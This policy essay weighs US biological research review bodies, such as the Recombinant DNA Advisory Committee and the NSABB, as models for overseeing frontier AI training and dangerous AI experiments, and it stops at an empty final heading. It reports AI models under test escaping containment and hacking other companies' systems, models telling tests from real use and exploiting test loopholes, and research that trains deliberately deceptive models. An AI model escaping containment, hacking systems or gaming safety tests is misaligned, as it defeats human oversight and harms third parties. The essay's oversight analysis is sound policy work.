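# National review bodies for high-risk research as models for frontier AI oversight

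## What a national review body does and why one is proposed for frontier AI

A national review body is a committee or office that a government uses to examine risky research on behalf of the whole country. Since 1974, the United States has used such bodies to review experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, trials that put new genes into patients, and studies that might make a virus spread more easily. The common worry was that the research would harm people who had no part in it. Americans now disagree over how to oversee the most advanced AI, and one option is a similar body. It could review plans to train the most capable AI models before training starts, or experiments in which researchers deliberately make an AI system dangerous in order to study it.

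### Prior review

In prior review, someone other than the researchers examines a project before it may start or receive money, and considers whether it should go ahead, perhaps in altered form. Ordinary safety rules, by contrast, set out how every laboratory should handle a given germ and leave each laboratory to apply them.

The usual reason for wanting an outsider is that researchers gain from a successful result while strangers carry part of the risk. With a virus that could cause a pandemic, the strangers are potentially everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, counts as the affected public all those who could fall ill or die from an infection. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the policy dispute concerns properties that make germs more dangerous.)

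A national body closely reviews only some projects. Researchers usually assess their own work first, then a committee at their university or institute does, then the funder. Someone along the way has to decide that a project must go to the national body, a decision known as referral. Even a body that receives every project has to choose which ones to review closely. For example, researchers at institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had to send every proposed trial of gene transfer into patients to the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the committee was by then selecting only about 20 percent of them a year for fuller review.

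Whether a study is referred for review can matter more than the quality of the reviewers. In an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to a cell, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into a bat coronavirus. Some critics hold that the study should have gone through the federal review that began in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that the study did not meet the criteria. If the critics are right, the mistake was not referring the study, and a better review panel would not have helped because the study never reached it.

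A reviewer has to weigh a project's risks against its benefits, and some researchers doubt that anyone can do this reliably for rare disasters. Data are limited, and no single US repository collects reports of laboratory accidents. Defenders of risk-benefit assessment reply that people in other fields routinely assess risk with incomplete data. Reviewers of AI projects would face a similar problem if they relied on test results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

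### Four powers

A review body's legal powers determine what it can do about a bad project. There are four main powers, and a body may hold several at once.

A national review body may be advisory, like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board has up to 25 voting members, from virologists to lawyers, who give recommendations to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the NIH Director and other officials, but the officials are free to ignore them. The board is also cheap to run, at $147,127 a year plus a fifth of one staff member's time, according to the charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page.

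A national review body may set conditions on funding. A government that pays for research can attach rules to the money, and those rules can also cover work it doesn't fund. NIH requires institutions that take its grants to follow its safety rules for recombinant DNA, the NIH Guidelines, even in projects that someone else pays for. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also works through funding, by banning federal money for the most dangerous gain-of-function work. A stricter bill now before Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would have a board vote on whether an agency could fund a high-risk project at all. Even that board would decide only about federal money, so a company that neither holds nor wants a grant could proceed without its approval.

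A national review body may have the power to license research. Because this makes unlicensed work illegal no matter who pays for it, the power has to come from a statute. The closest equivalent in American biology is the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress created after the terrorist attacks of 2001 to control a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins. People and organisations must register before they may hold anything on the list. The program had 8,599 registered individuals and 226 registered entities, according to its 2023 annual report. Its officials also review each entity's plans for safety, security and accidents.

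Finally, a review body may investigate after an accident or a breach, establish what happened and impose a penalty. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can investigate violations of the select-agent rules and fine individuals as well as organisations. Unlike prior review, this doesn't delay research before it begins, and the investigator can work from facts rather than forecasts. However, it does little good if the first accident is irreversible.

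### The three American models

Three American arrangements recur in comparisons with AI: the RAC, the NSABB, and the review process known as Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The NSABB is the younger of the two committees; the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* cites a charter of March 2004. "Dual use" here describes legitimate research whose results others could use to cause harm. P3CO was a procedure inside a government department and had no public standing committee. The White House issued guidance for such reviews in January 2017, and HHS, which published its framework that December, was the only department to develop a process under it. The July 2026 policy replaced P3CO, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

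| | RAC | NSABB | P3CO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1974 to 2019 | From 2004; latest listed charter filed April 2024 for two years | 2017 to 2026 |
| Parent agency | NIH | HHS, with staff from NIH | HHS, under White House guidance |
| What it reviewed | Recombinant DNA research; in later years, proposed trials of gene transfer into patients | Policies and questions about biosafety and dual-use research | Funding proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
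| Legal force | Submission was a condition of NIH funding; the committee began as a formal regulator and became an adviser | Advice only | A condition of HHS funding |
| Who could say no | In later years the Food and Drug Administration, which regulated the trials | The agencies that received the advice | The funder, by withholding the money |

The three bodies could forbid very little, which matters for anyone using them as models for AI oversight. None could stop a project at a company that took no federal money. The NSABB mostly considered how the system of oversight should work, so its record provides little evidence of how well a panel can judge experiments one by one. The RAC did judge individual projects, and did so in public, but by 2014 it shared oversight of the field with a regulator that had stronger powers. Select-agent registration is a better precedent for legal compulsion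 than any of them, but it mainly controls who may hold a dangerous germ and where, so it is of limited use as a model for a review body.

### Training runs and dangerous experiments

Two quite different activities could come before an AI review body.

A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such models are general-purpose, which Bengio and colleagues define as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers feed a very large amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which a computer changes gradually until the network predicts the data well. They then refine the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The fear is that, even if nobody intends harm, the model will turn out during or after training to have abilities that its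 developers did not foresee or cannot contain.

AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that more computing power will keep producing better models. That money pays for more than training, but it gives an idea of how much a company has at stake when a reviewer asks it to wait.

A dangerous AI experiment deliberately produces or elicits a harmful capability or tendency in an AI system, or removes the safeguards against one, in order to study it. Researchers might train a model to deceive its users to check whether their detection methods catch it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. Or they might switch off a model's refusals to measure how much it could help an attacker. These experiments create the harmful property on purpose, whereas in an ordinary training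 run it would be an unwelcome by-product. They may also need only a few researchers and a modest model that someone else has already trained.

Dangerous experiments are therefore the closer match to what the biological bodies reviewed. An experiment has a question, a method and a team, and a reviewer can ask for changes before it begins. Some biologists and ethicists argue that gain-of-function work on germs that could cause a pandemic is acceptable only if no safer method would bring the same public health benefit. A reviewer could similarly ask an AI team whether a weaker model, or one without internet access, would answer its research question equally well.

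That test suits commercial training runs poorly because the company does not want a weaker model. It is also hard to say when a run begins. When OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026, it stopped some reinforcement learning, held back its largest planned run, continued smaller training and testing, and let other work resume case by case. A licensing body would have to define which of these activities need permission and how large a change to an approved run requires a new decision.

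A body that reviewed only experiments would miss a dangerous ability that emerged during ordinary training, while one that reviewed only very large training runs would miss a small team that removed the safeguards from an existing model. AI companies also do both at once, testing frontier models for dangerous abilities while still training them, so a rule written for one activity could easily cover or exempt the other by accident.

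### Why the question is live in late 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the safeguards it would require before going further. In September one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had teams of its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant human direction) attack the repaired defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed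 training on 1 October. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to restart. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that Congress had passed no federal AI law and that US policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, so it appears that no national body had to approve either the tests or the restart. The US government did force Anthropic, a rival developer, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, but an order to suspend a model does not establish a regular procedure for examining the work beforehand.

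### Five positions and where they part

Few writers have proposed copying a biological review body outright. Much of the case for the committee, the advisory board and the review of single experiments therefore has to come from the record in biology, while licensing and audits already have advocates in Washington. The five positions are these:

- An open standing committee, like the RAC, would discuss risky AI projects in public and advise on them.
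- An expert advisory board, like the NSABB, would help the government write its policy and leave decisions on single projects to others.
- Case-by-case review, as under P3CO, would apply to a defined class of dangerous experiments before they could go ahead.
- A statutory board would license frontier training, much as the proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would require permits for work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.
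- Audits and incident investigation would take the place of prior approval, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups have asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, alongside binding safety standards.

People disagree about whether anyone can define a dangerous AI experiment clearly enough for researchers to know when they must submit one. Review is also hard to compel, because grant conditions do not bind a company that funds its own research, and even a licensing law may send work abroad. People disagree about secrecy because open meetings let outsiders check the reviewers but can also spread the details of a dangerous method. Independence is disputed too, since a reviewer inside the agency that sponsors the research may find it hard to refuse. Expertise is another concern, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies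 under review. Some people read the record of biological research review as evidence that review reduces risk, while others read it as evidence that review mostly adds delay and cost.

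## The case for an open standing committee like the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The best argument for a committee like the RAC is that it can start work before anyone knows how dangerous a new technology is. Its members can write cautious rules early, discuss the most worrying experiments in public, and drop rules as evidence comes in. The RAC did this with laboratory work on recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers join from different sources) and later with gene therapy in patients.

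Most of the RAC's defenders have been thinking of medicine. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) called the committee's value "immense" and credited its public discussions with earning trust. It also cited Nancy King, who had suggested in 2002 that the RAC could be a model for other fields because its review of one trial produced guidance for many. These observers were informed, but they did not measure how much harm the committee prevented. Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) proposed local committees for AI research with a federal committee above them, based on the system that the RAC once headed.

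### From a moratorium to graded rules

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and NIH created the RAC that year. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out how the research could safely resume.

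The conclusions from Asilomar replaced the general halt with grades of risk. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), they gave the RAC a way to sort experiments by hazard, match precautions to it, and identify work that should still wait. The RAC drew on them when it drafted the NIH Guidelines, which NIH published in 1976.

The precautions combine physical and biological containment. Physical containment uses equipment, building design and laboratory practice to stop an organism getting out. *Appendix G* of the Guidelines defines four levels of physical containment for standard laboratory experiments, Biosafety Levels 1 to 4. Biological containment uses a weakened host organism that is unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm.

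NIH left most of the checking to the institutions. Even before the Guidelines were ready, it made grants for recombinant DNA research conditional on each institution setting up a committee to review risks and certify that adequate safety measures were in place. These are now called institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), and Jordan counted 1,362 of them registered with NIH in September 2019.

Most experiments needed no review beyond the IBC, and the most routine ones needed only a notice to it or nothing at all. National review was for the highest-risk classes. About 45 years after Berg's letter singled out similar work, both the IBC and the NIH director had to approve experiments giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. NIH also had to rule on the containment for experiments that cloned extremely potent toxins.

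Some officials wanted formal regulations instead of guidelines. Members of Congress proposed bills that would have covered privately funded research and created a national commission, but none became law. Defenders of the RAC can count the lack of legislation as an advantage, since NIH could amend its own rules without waiting for Congress. But those rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many followed them voluntarily.

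### How review of gene therapy loosened

Gene transfer into patients is a good example of a class of experiment for which the RAC and NIH began with strict rules and relaxed them over time. After a presidential commission reported in 1982 on the ethics of genetic engineering, NIH created a gene therapy subcommittee of the RAC. In 1985 the subcommittee, chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters, drafted the "Points to Consider", a list of more than 100 scientific and ethical questions about a proposed trial.

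When the RAC approved its first gene transfer protocol (the written plan for a trial) in 1988, researchers had known for about three years what the committee would ask. Even so, the Institute of Medicine found that the approval was delayed because the investigators were reluctant to share safety data, fearing that this would hurt their chances of publication. An AI company with trade secrets to protect would have at least as strong a reason to withhold information.

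At first the RAC reviewed every protocol, and the NIH director issued approvals based on its decisions. In the early 1990s the number of trials grew quickly, and many were alike. Each also had to pass the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an IBC and an institutional review board, the local committee that protects research subjects. The RAC introduced a faster procedure in 1993. Two years later NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take main responsibility for gene therapy and that NIH would hold public reviews only of novel protocols.

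In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the RAC, explaining that it had always given up oversight of parts of the field once they "reached maturity". After public resistance, NIH kept the committee but ended its power to approve individual protocols. Researchers still had to submit their plans, and the RAC could still examine them in public.

Safety evidence was only one reason for these changes. Reviewers had gained experience, and the FDA alone had looked at hundreds of proposals by 1993, but the RAC was also overloaded and duplicating the work of a stronger regulator. The history of gene therapy therefore does not prove that a committee relaxes its rules only when the data justify it.

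The RAC stayed useful as an adviser. In 2000, the year after Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial, NIH moved the RAC's public reviews ahead of the local ones so that local committees could use its advice. A group of its clinical members also met every quarter to review serious adverse events across all the trials and look for patterns that no single hospital or company was well placed to see.

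### The 2014 recommendations

By 2014 few protocols seemed to need a public hearing. The Institute of Medicine recommended holding one only if the other oversight bodies could not review the protocol adequately and it also met at least one of these criteria:

- It used a vector (the carrier, often a disabled virus, that delivers the gene), genetic material or delivery method that nobody had yet tried in people.
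- Its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model of unconfirmed value.
- It carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known and that regulators might struggle to assess.

The NIH director could still select other protocols that raised significant social or ethical concerns.

The panel applied its criteria to protocols that the RAC had recently chosen for public review. One trial would inject a gene into the brain and spinal cord of children with giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease. Both the gene and the route were new, so the panel would have kept the public review. Another trial tested the gene product E10-A against head and neck cancer. The RAC had chosen it because nobody had used the product in a US trial. Researchers had already evaluated its gene, vector and route elsewhere, so the panel would have let it go ahead without public review. A further trial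 would give brain tumour patients a virus intravenously, and the panel's answer depended on whether the FDA and local committees could judge the toxic effects themselves.

An AI committee could use a similar rule, with public review for the first experiment of a new kind and local review for close repeats. The panel also wanted the NIH director to choose the cases, because a committee that selects its own work can prolong its own existence. That would be a reason to have someone outside an AI committee choose its cases.

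The panel also recommended that NIH consider whether other emerging technologies needed extra oversight, with the RAC as one possible model. The recommendation covered only technologies that had reached research on human patients, so it gives little direct support for reviewing AI training or laboratory experiments on AI models.

### The dispute over the 2019 ending

In August 2018 NIH proposed ending the RAC's review of individual trials, and it received 43 comments on the proposal. NIH (2019) ended the reviews in April 2019, arguing that researchers were sending the same protocols and safety reports to both NIH and the FDA, which other clinical researchers did not have to do, and that the existing oversight had kept pace with the science.

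Critics replied that gene transfer still involved unknowns, especially since the arrival of genome editing, and that no other body offered the RAC's open forum. One commenter argued that the small number of public reviews since NIH changed the rules in 2016 did not show that such reviews were unneeded, because RAC members might have reviewed more protocols if they had been free to. Others said that IBCs lacked the expertise to judge clinical protocols and relied on the RAC's discussions. Some wanted IBCs to still be able to request a RAC review, particularly for trials in children.

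NIH answered that there was too little evidence to justify special oversight for this one field. This was its strongest point, since the Institute of Medicine had described the risks of gene transfer as similar to those of other emerging science. NIH's answer on expertise was weaker. It said that IBCs had always been responsible for biosafety and could call in outside experts, and that doubting their ability to work without the RAC undermined their authority. But responsibility for biosafety did not guarantee that IBCs had the knowledge to make good decisions, and the 2014 panel had warned that some local committees lacked it. NIH also stopped updating the public database of gene transfer trials, so local reviewers lost both the national committee and a source of precedents.

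NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). The new committee would discuss emerging biotechnologies in public and advise the NIH director, but not review individual gene transfer trials. In 2021 it reported on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. NIH later updated the Guidelines' provisions on organisms that carry gene drives, after a 62-day public comment period (NIH, 2024). NExTRAC's role is thus closer to the NSABB's than to the early RAC's.

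### The draft that would replace the Guidelines

NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines themselves. It released a draft biosafety policy on 19 August 2026, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invites responses until 19 October. As of early October, the policy is still a draft, and it would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

The Guidelines apply to research that uses a particular technique, making recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft covers a wider range of hazards in biomedical laboratories, including toxins and unmodified germs that cause human disease, but leaves out genetically modified plants. It would still bind only institutions that take NIH money. The wider scope suggests a problem for AI rules that depend only on how developers build a model, such as how much computing power they use, because a dangerous project may not use the listed method.

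The draft also passes more decisions to local committees (IBCs). An IBC now needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level for any project. Under the draft, NIH would decide the first request to lower containment for a germ in the two highest risk groups (NIH, 2026). Once NIH had approved such work at the lower level, IBCs could approve it themselves. They could also let a single member clear some low-risk experiments. In return, institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website.

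In NIH's summary of the changes, NIH staff make the national decisions, with no role for a standing committee. If the final policy keeps this arrangement, the graded rules and local committees of the 1970s will have long outlasted the open national committee above them. Anyone who proposes the RAC as a model for AI has to explain why the national committee is worth reviving when NIH has chosen to do without it.

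### An AI version

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from AI, held a conference at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Participants drew up 23 principles for AI, but these did not create containment levels or a review committee.

Jordan's design is much closer to the biological system. Each institution would have an AI research review committee of at least seven people, including experts in AI programming and at least one community member from outside the institution. It would register with a government agency and give written assurances that it followed the rules. The committee would consider only the harm a project might cause, not whether AI research is worthwhile in general. Congress would authorise a federal committee to review the riskier cases.

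Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups, as biologists do with germs. Algorithms that adjust a game to its player belong in the lowest group. Autocorrect is in the next one up, because it might weaken people's ability to write. The highest group includes superintelligent systems that could copy themselves and escape human control. Her levels of review follow those of the NIH Guidelines closely:

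| Review required | Recombinant DNA example | AI example in Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Local and national review | Giving a microbe drug resistance that could weaken control of a disease | Deploying a high-risk system without reliable means of correction or shutdown |
| Local review, with national advice or a ruling on containment | Cloning an extremely potent toxin | Deploying a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
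| Local approval and national review before people take part | Transferring modified genes into patients | Piloting a self-correcting algorithm with monitored volunteers |
| Local approval before work starts | Testing live modified microbes in animals at Biosafety Level 2 or above | Testing a learning algorithm without human or animal contact |
| Notice to the local committee | Creating rodents with inherited genetic changes at the lowest containment level | Reverse engineering an existing system in a laboratory or course |
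| None | Buying genetically modified rodents | Buying a commercial system to study its characteristics |

The last row shows how the comparison can mislead. A laboratory that buys a modified mouse knows roughly what it is getting, but a team that acquires a capable AI model can remove its safeguards or train it to deceive, turning an exempt purchase into the start of a dangerous experiment. Jordan's examples do not cover such changes to a model, though her rule on reverse engineering might require the team to notify the local committee.

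Frontier training fits no better, since none of her examples is a large training run and her risk groups mostly classify systems by what people will use them for. The same frontier model can correct spelling and help diagnose patients, and it may also have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted. A biosafety committee can usually look up a germ's risk group before an experiment starts, but an AI committee would have to guess the risk group of a model that does not yet exist.

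Jordan acknowledges that review boards can become slow, costly and rigid, that powerful interests can capture them, and that researchers may evade boards with too little power to investigate or enforce. She also doubts that one federal body could handle every AI project, so she would have local committees review projects first.

### Whether the conditions of the 1970s hold for AI

Early recombinant DNA research was done by a small community that relied heavily on public money and had asked for rules. Frontier training is also done by a small group, because few companies can pay for the computing power. Dangerous AI experiments don't require that much computing power, so a committee that knew every frontier developer might still not know who was removing safeguards from a published model.

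Public funding is the condition that frontier AI most clearly doesn't meet. A rule like NIH's would cover universities that receive federal research money, but not the companies that pay for most frontier training with their own money.

AI companies have shown some interest in rules. OpenAI has twice paused its own training after containment failures, and Anthropic has pitched a safety bill to lawmakers. But Berg and his colleagues asked every laboratory, including their own, to stop the same experiments before any accident had happened, while OpenAI stopped only its own work, and only after its models had broken into other companies' systems.

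A committee for AI would also lack the institutions that surrounded the RAC. AI companies have no established network of registered review committees to filter cases and carry out national advice, so someone would have to build one first. When the RAC gave up its power over gene therapy, the FDA still had to approve each trial. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, so if an AI committee relaxed its rules too early, nobody could catch the mistake.

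Speed is another difficulty, because the RAC met in person only four times a year. Less than three months passed between the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's return to frontier training on 1 October, which is enough time for perhaps one regular meeting. A committee on that timetable could hardly approve each change to a training run. But it could publish its questions before the next run or experiment, as the RAC's subcommittee did for gene therapy in 1985, so companies would know what they would have to answer in public.

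## The case for an expert advisory board like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

A government could set up an AI version of the NSABB without first choosing a regulator or building a network of local committees. The board would need about two dozen experts, some officials with access to classified information, and someone in government to ask for its advice.

Such a board would bring together researchers, who can judge whether a result would help someone cause a disaster, and defence and intelligence officials, who know more about who might try. A board that advises every agency can also give them all the same definition of dangerous research, so that researchers can't take a project from a strict agency to a lax one. Because its advice isn't binding, companies and agencies have less reason to resist the board, and members can change their advice when the evidence changes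 without having to undo a legal decision.

The NSABB's record supports parts of this argument. The board saw new data and reversed its most famous recommendation just over three months after making it, and the government twice based policy on the board's definitions. But the government took nearly five years to respond officially to the first of those definitions.

### The Fink report and research "of concern"

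The board came out of a 2004 report by the National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. People usually call it the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the biologist who chaired the committee. Anthrax attacks in 2001 had made Americans worry about biological weapons, and *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* describes the alarm that followed two scientific papers, one of them about adding an immune-system gene to mousepox virus. The committee proposed a national advisory board and named seven classes of experiment that deserved expert discussion before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

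- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a germ more virulent, or a harmless one dangerous
- make a germ spread more easily
- change which species a germ can infect
- help a germ evade diagnosis or detection
- turn a germ or toxin into a usable weapon.

In 2007 the board defined "dual use research of concern" (DURC). NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) restates the definition as research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. Somebody could eventually misuse almost any result in biology, so the definition needs the words "reasonably" and "directly" to limit its scope.

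The definition of dual use research of concern leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), who had both served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the category had failed to clearly identify which research needed more scrutiny.

### Who sits on it and who sets its agenda

Under the board's NIH-published charter, the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the voting members for terms of up to four years. Voting members may include experts in law enforcement, export controls and scientific publishing, as well as biologists and doctors. At least eight departments and offices send non-voting members, including Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

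The board's main duty is to advise on policies for dual-use biomedical research that the government conducts or supports. If the Secretary asks, it also advises on training for workers in the highest-security laboratories and on how many such laboratories the country needs. Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year, but the published list shows fewer meetings in most years and none in some. An NIH employee calls the meetings and approves the agendas, so members who are worried about a subject can't take it up at a meeting without that employee's approval.

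### The 1918 flu papers

The board began meeting in June 2005 and faced its first hard question within months. Researchers had sequenced the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed an estimated 50 million people, and had built viruses carrying some or all of its genes. *Science* and *Nature* were about to publish the results. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *Science* had already consulted the heads of three government health bodies, who favoured publication. At the last minute, Michael Leavitt, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, insisted that the board examine the work.

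The board unanimously endorsed publication. Fauci and Gerberding (2005), in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, wrote that the government agreed because anyone with the will and the means could already use the techniques, and because the findings could help scientists notice dangerous changes in the H5N1 bird flu then circulating in Asia. That virus had already acquired five of ten genetic changes associated with human-to-human spread in 1918.

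However, Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because a presidential directive allowed unclassified research to be published. The board's approval is therefore weak evidence of its influence.

### H5N1 and the advice to withhold details

In the autumn of 2011 the board received two more influenza papers, one from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. Each group had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model how flu spreads among people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

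NIH had funded both studies, yet nobody had sent them for national review before the results were ready for publication. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, explains that White House national security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with HHS, which asked the board for advice. The board and a working group then spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed meetings.

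On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members wrote that their recommendation was unanimous and had no precedent in the life sciences. HHS agreed and passed on the advice, which it described as non-binding. A month later, neither journal had published, and 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar work, which they later extended to about a year.

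So the advice had an effect without legal force. But the plan also required a secure way to give the missing details to public health researchers who needed them. The government said it was working on one. Ken Berns, a board member, later said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

### The reversal and the dissent

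In February 2012 the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a meeting convened by the World Health Organization. They then revised their papers. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March and heard from flu specialists, journal editors and security experts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 that Fouchier should publish his data, methods and conclusions after further scientific clarification, provided that he did not add information on how to build a strain that was both highly lethal and airborne.

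The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the mutated viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. They feared that if the United States withheld useful information, other countries would become less willing to cooperate on pandemic flu.

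The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper therefore gave immediate help to anyone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and the surveillance system was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Eighteen well-informed people had read the same manuscript and could not agree on whether it described a dangerous virus. An AI board should expect similar disagreements over what a test result means.

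One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, also objected to how NIH had run the meeting. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported that he wrote in a leaked letter that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that the experts who judged how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody from frontline H5N1 control had spoken. He called the classified security briefing incomplete and close to useless. Osterholm directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reported that NIH denied aiming for a particular outcome and said the board's task was to consider the revised papers, not to reconsider the originals.

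Ehrlich, who also dissented, found Osterholm's points valid. She later argued for replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board, because members could not correct leaks and misunderstandings without breaking confidentiality.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the March advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

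Both sides on the board wanted review to happen much earlier. The board had proposed a system for this in its 2007 report but could not make anyone act on it. *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes the proposal as still waiting for an official response in late 2011. The government revived it only in March 2012, with a policy that covered federally funded research on 15 germs and toxins. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) says that policy would have captured the H5N1 work if it had been in place when the researchers first proposed the work.

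### The 2016 and 2023 reports

In July 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, officials dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that the dismissals came in an email sent on a Sunday night, and two of the members said they had no warning. That October the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research and asked the board how the government should evaluate such work.

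NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) proposed extra review for any research that scientists could reasonably expect to create a pathogen that would probably both spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Earlier rules had relied on lists of pathogens, but this proposal applied regardless of the organism researchers started with. Epstein considers this a significant advance because it tied review to the risk of what an experiment would produce.

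The board also listed eight conditions for funding. The project had to:

- have scientific merit and promise a high impact on its field
- create only a pathogen that could arise naturally
- offer potential benefits that justified the risks
- have no safer method that would work equally well
- take place in an institution able to handle accidents and security breaches
- lead to broad sharing of the results
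- have funding that allowed continuing oversight
- be ethically justifiable.

Epstein thinks the second condition is especially important. If a germ would never have appeared outside the laboratory, studying it offers little protection, and the research itself creates the threat. A reviewer could similarly ask an AI team that wants to train a deceptive model whether that kind of deception could plausibly arise in ordinary training.

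White House guidance in January 2017 adopted the board's definition and most of its conditions, with some changes. A pathogen now had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, whether or not it could evolve naturally, and researchers had to communicate results "responsibly" instead of sharing them broadly. The guidance also fully exempted surveillance and vaccine production, which the board had named as examples of work that would usually not need review.

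The board returned to the subject in a report published in March 2023. An earlier draft, NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations*, proposed reconsidering those exemptions and adding an urgent review procedure for emergencies. It also recommended extending the definition to highly transmissible pathogens of low or moderate virulence, since a pathogen that kills a small share of the people it infects can still overwhelm hospitals if it infects enough people. Other proposals were to give universities clearer duties and to have the government consider publishing summaries of its decisions.

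The draft also supported considering whether to bring pandemic pathogens into the DURC system, and the White House put both under a single policy in May 2024. Like its predecessors, that policy covered only government-funded work. According to Epstein, it dropped the safeguard against creating a germ that would otherwise have been unlikely to cause a pandemic.

### The board in 2025 and 2026

The NSABB now looks nearly dormant. NIH lists five voting members, including the chair, out of a possible 25. A quorum is a majority of the members eligible to vote, so three members could form one. The last listed meeting was on 21 November 2024. Federal law requires the government to have such a board, but its last listed charter expired in April 2026 unless officials renewed it.

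The board has unfinished work on AI. Under the 2024 policy, the government asked it how to reduce the risks from computer models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The board was to consider how to test AI models for dual-use biological abilities, when to release a model, and how developers could check who their customers are. This is the closest the United States has come to using a biological advisory board for AI, but NIH lists no report from the work.

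### From experiments to model capabilities

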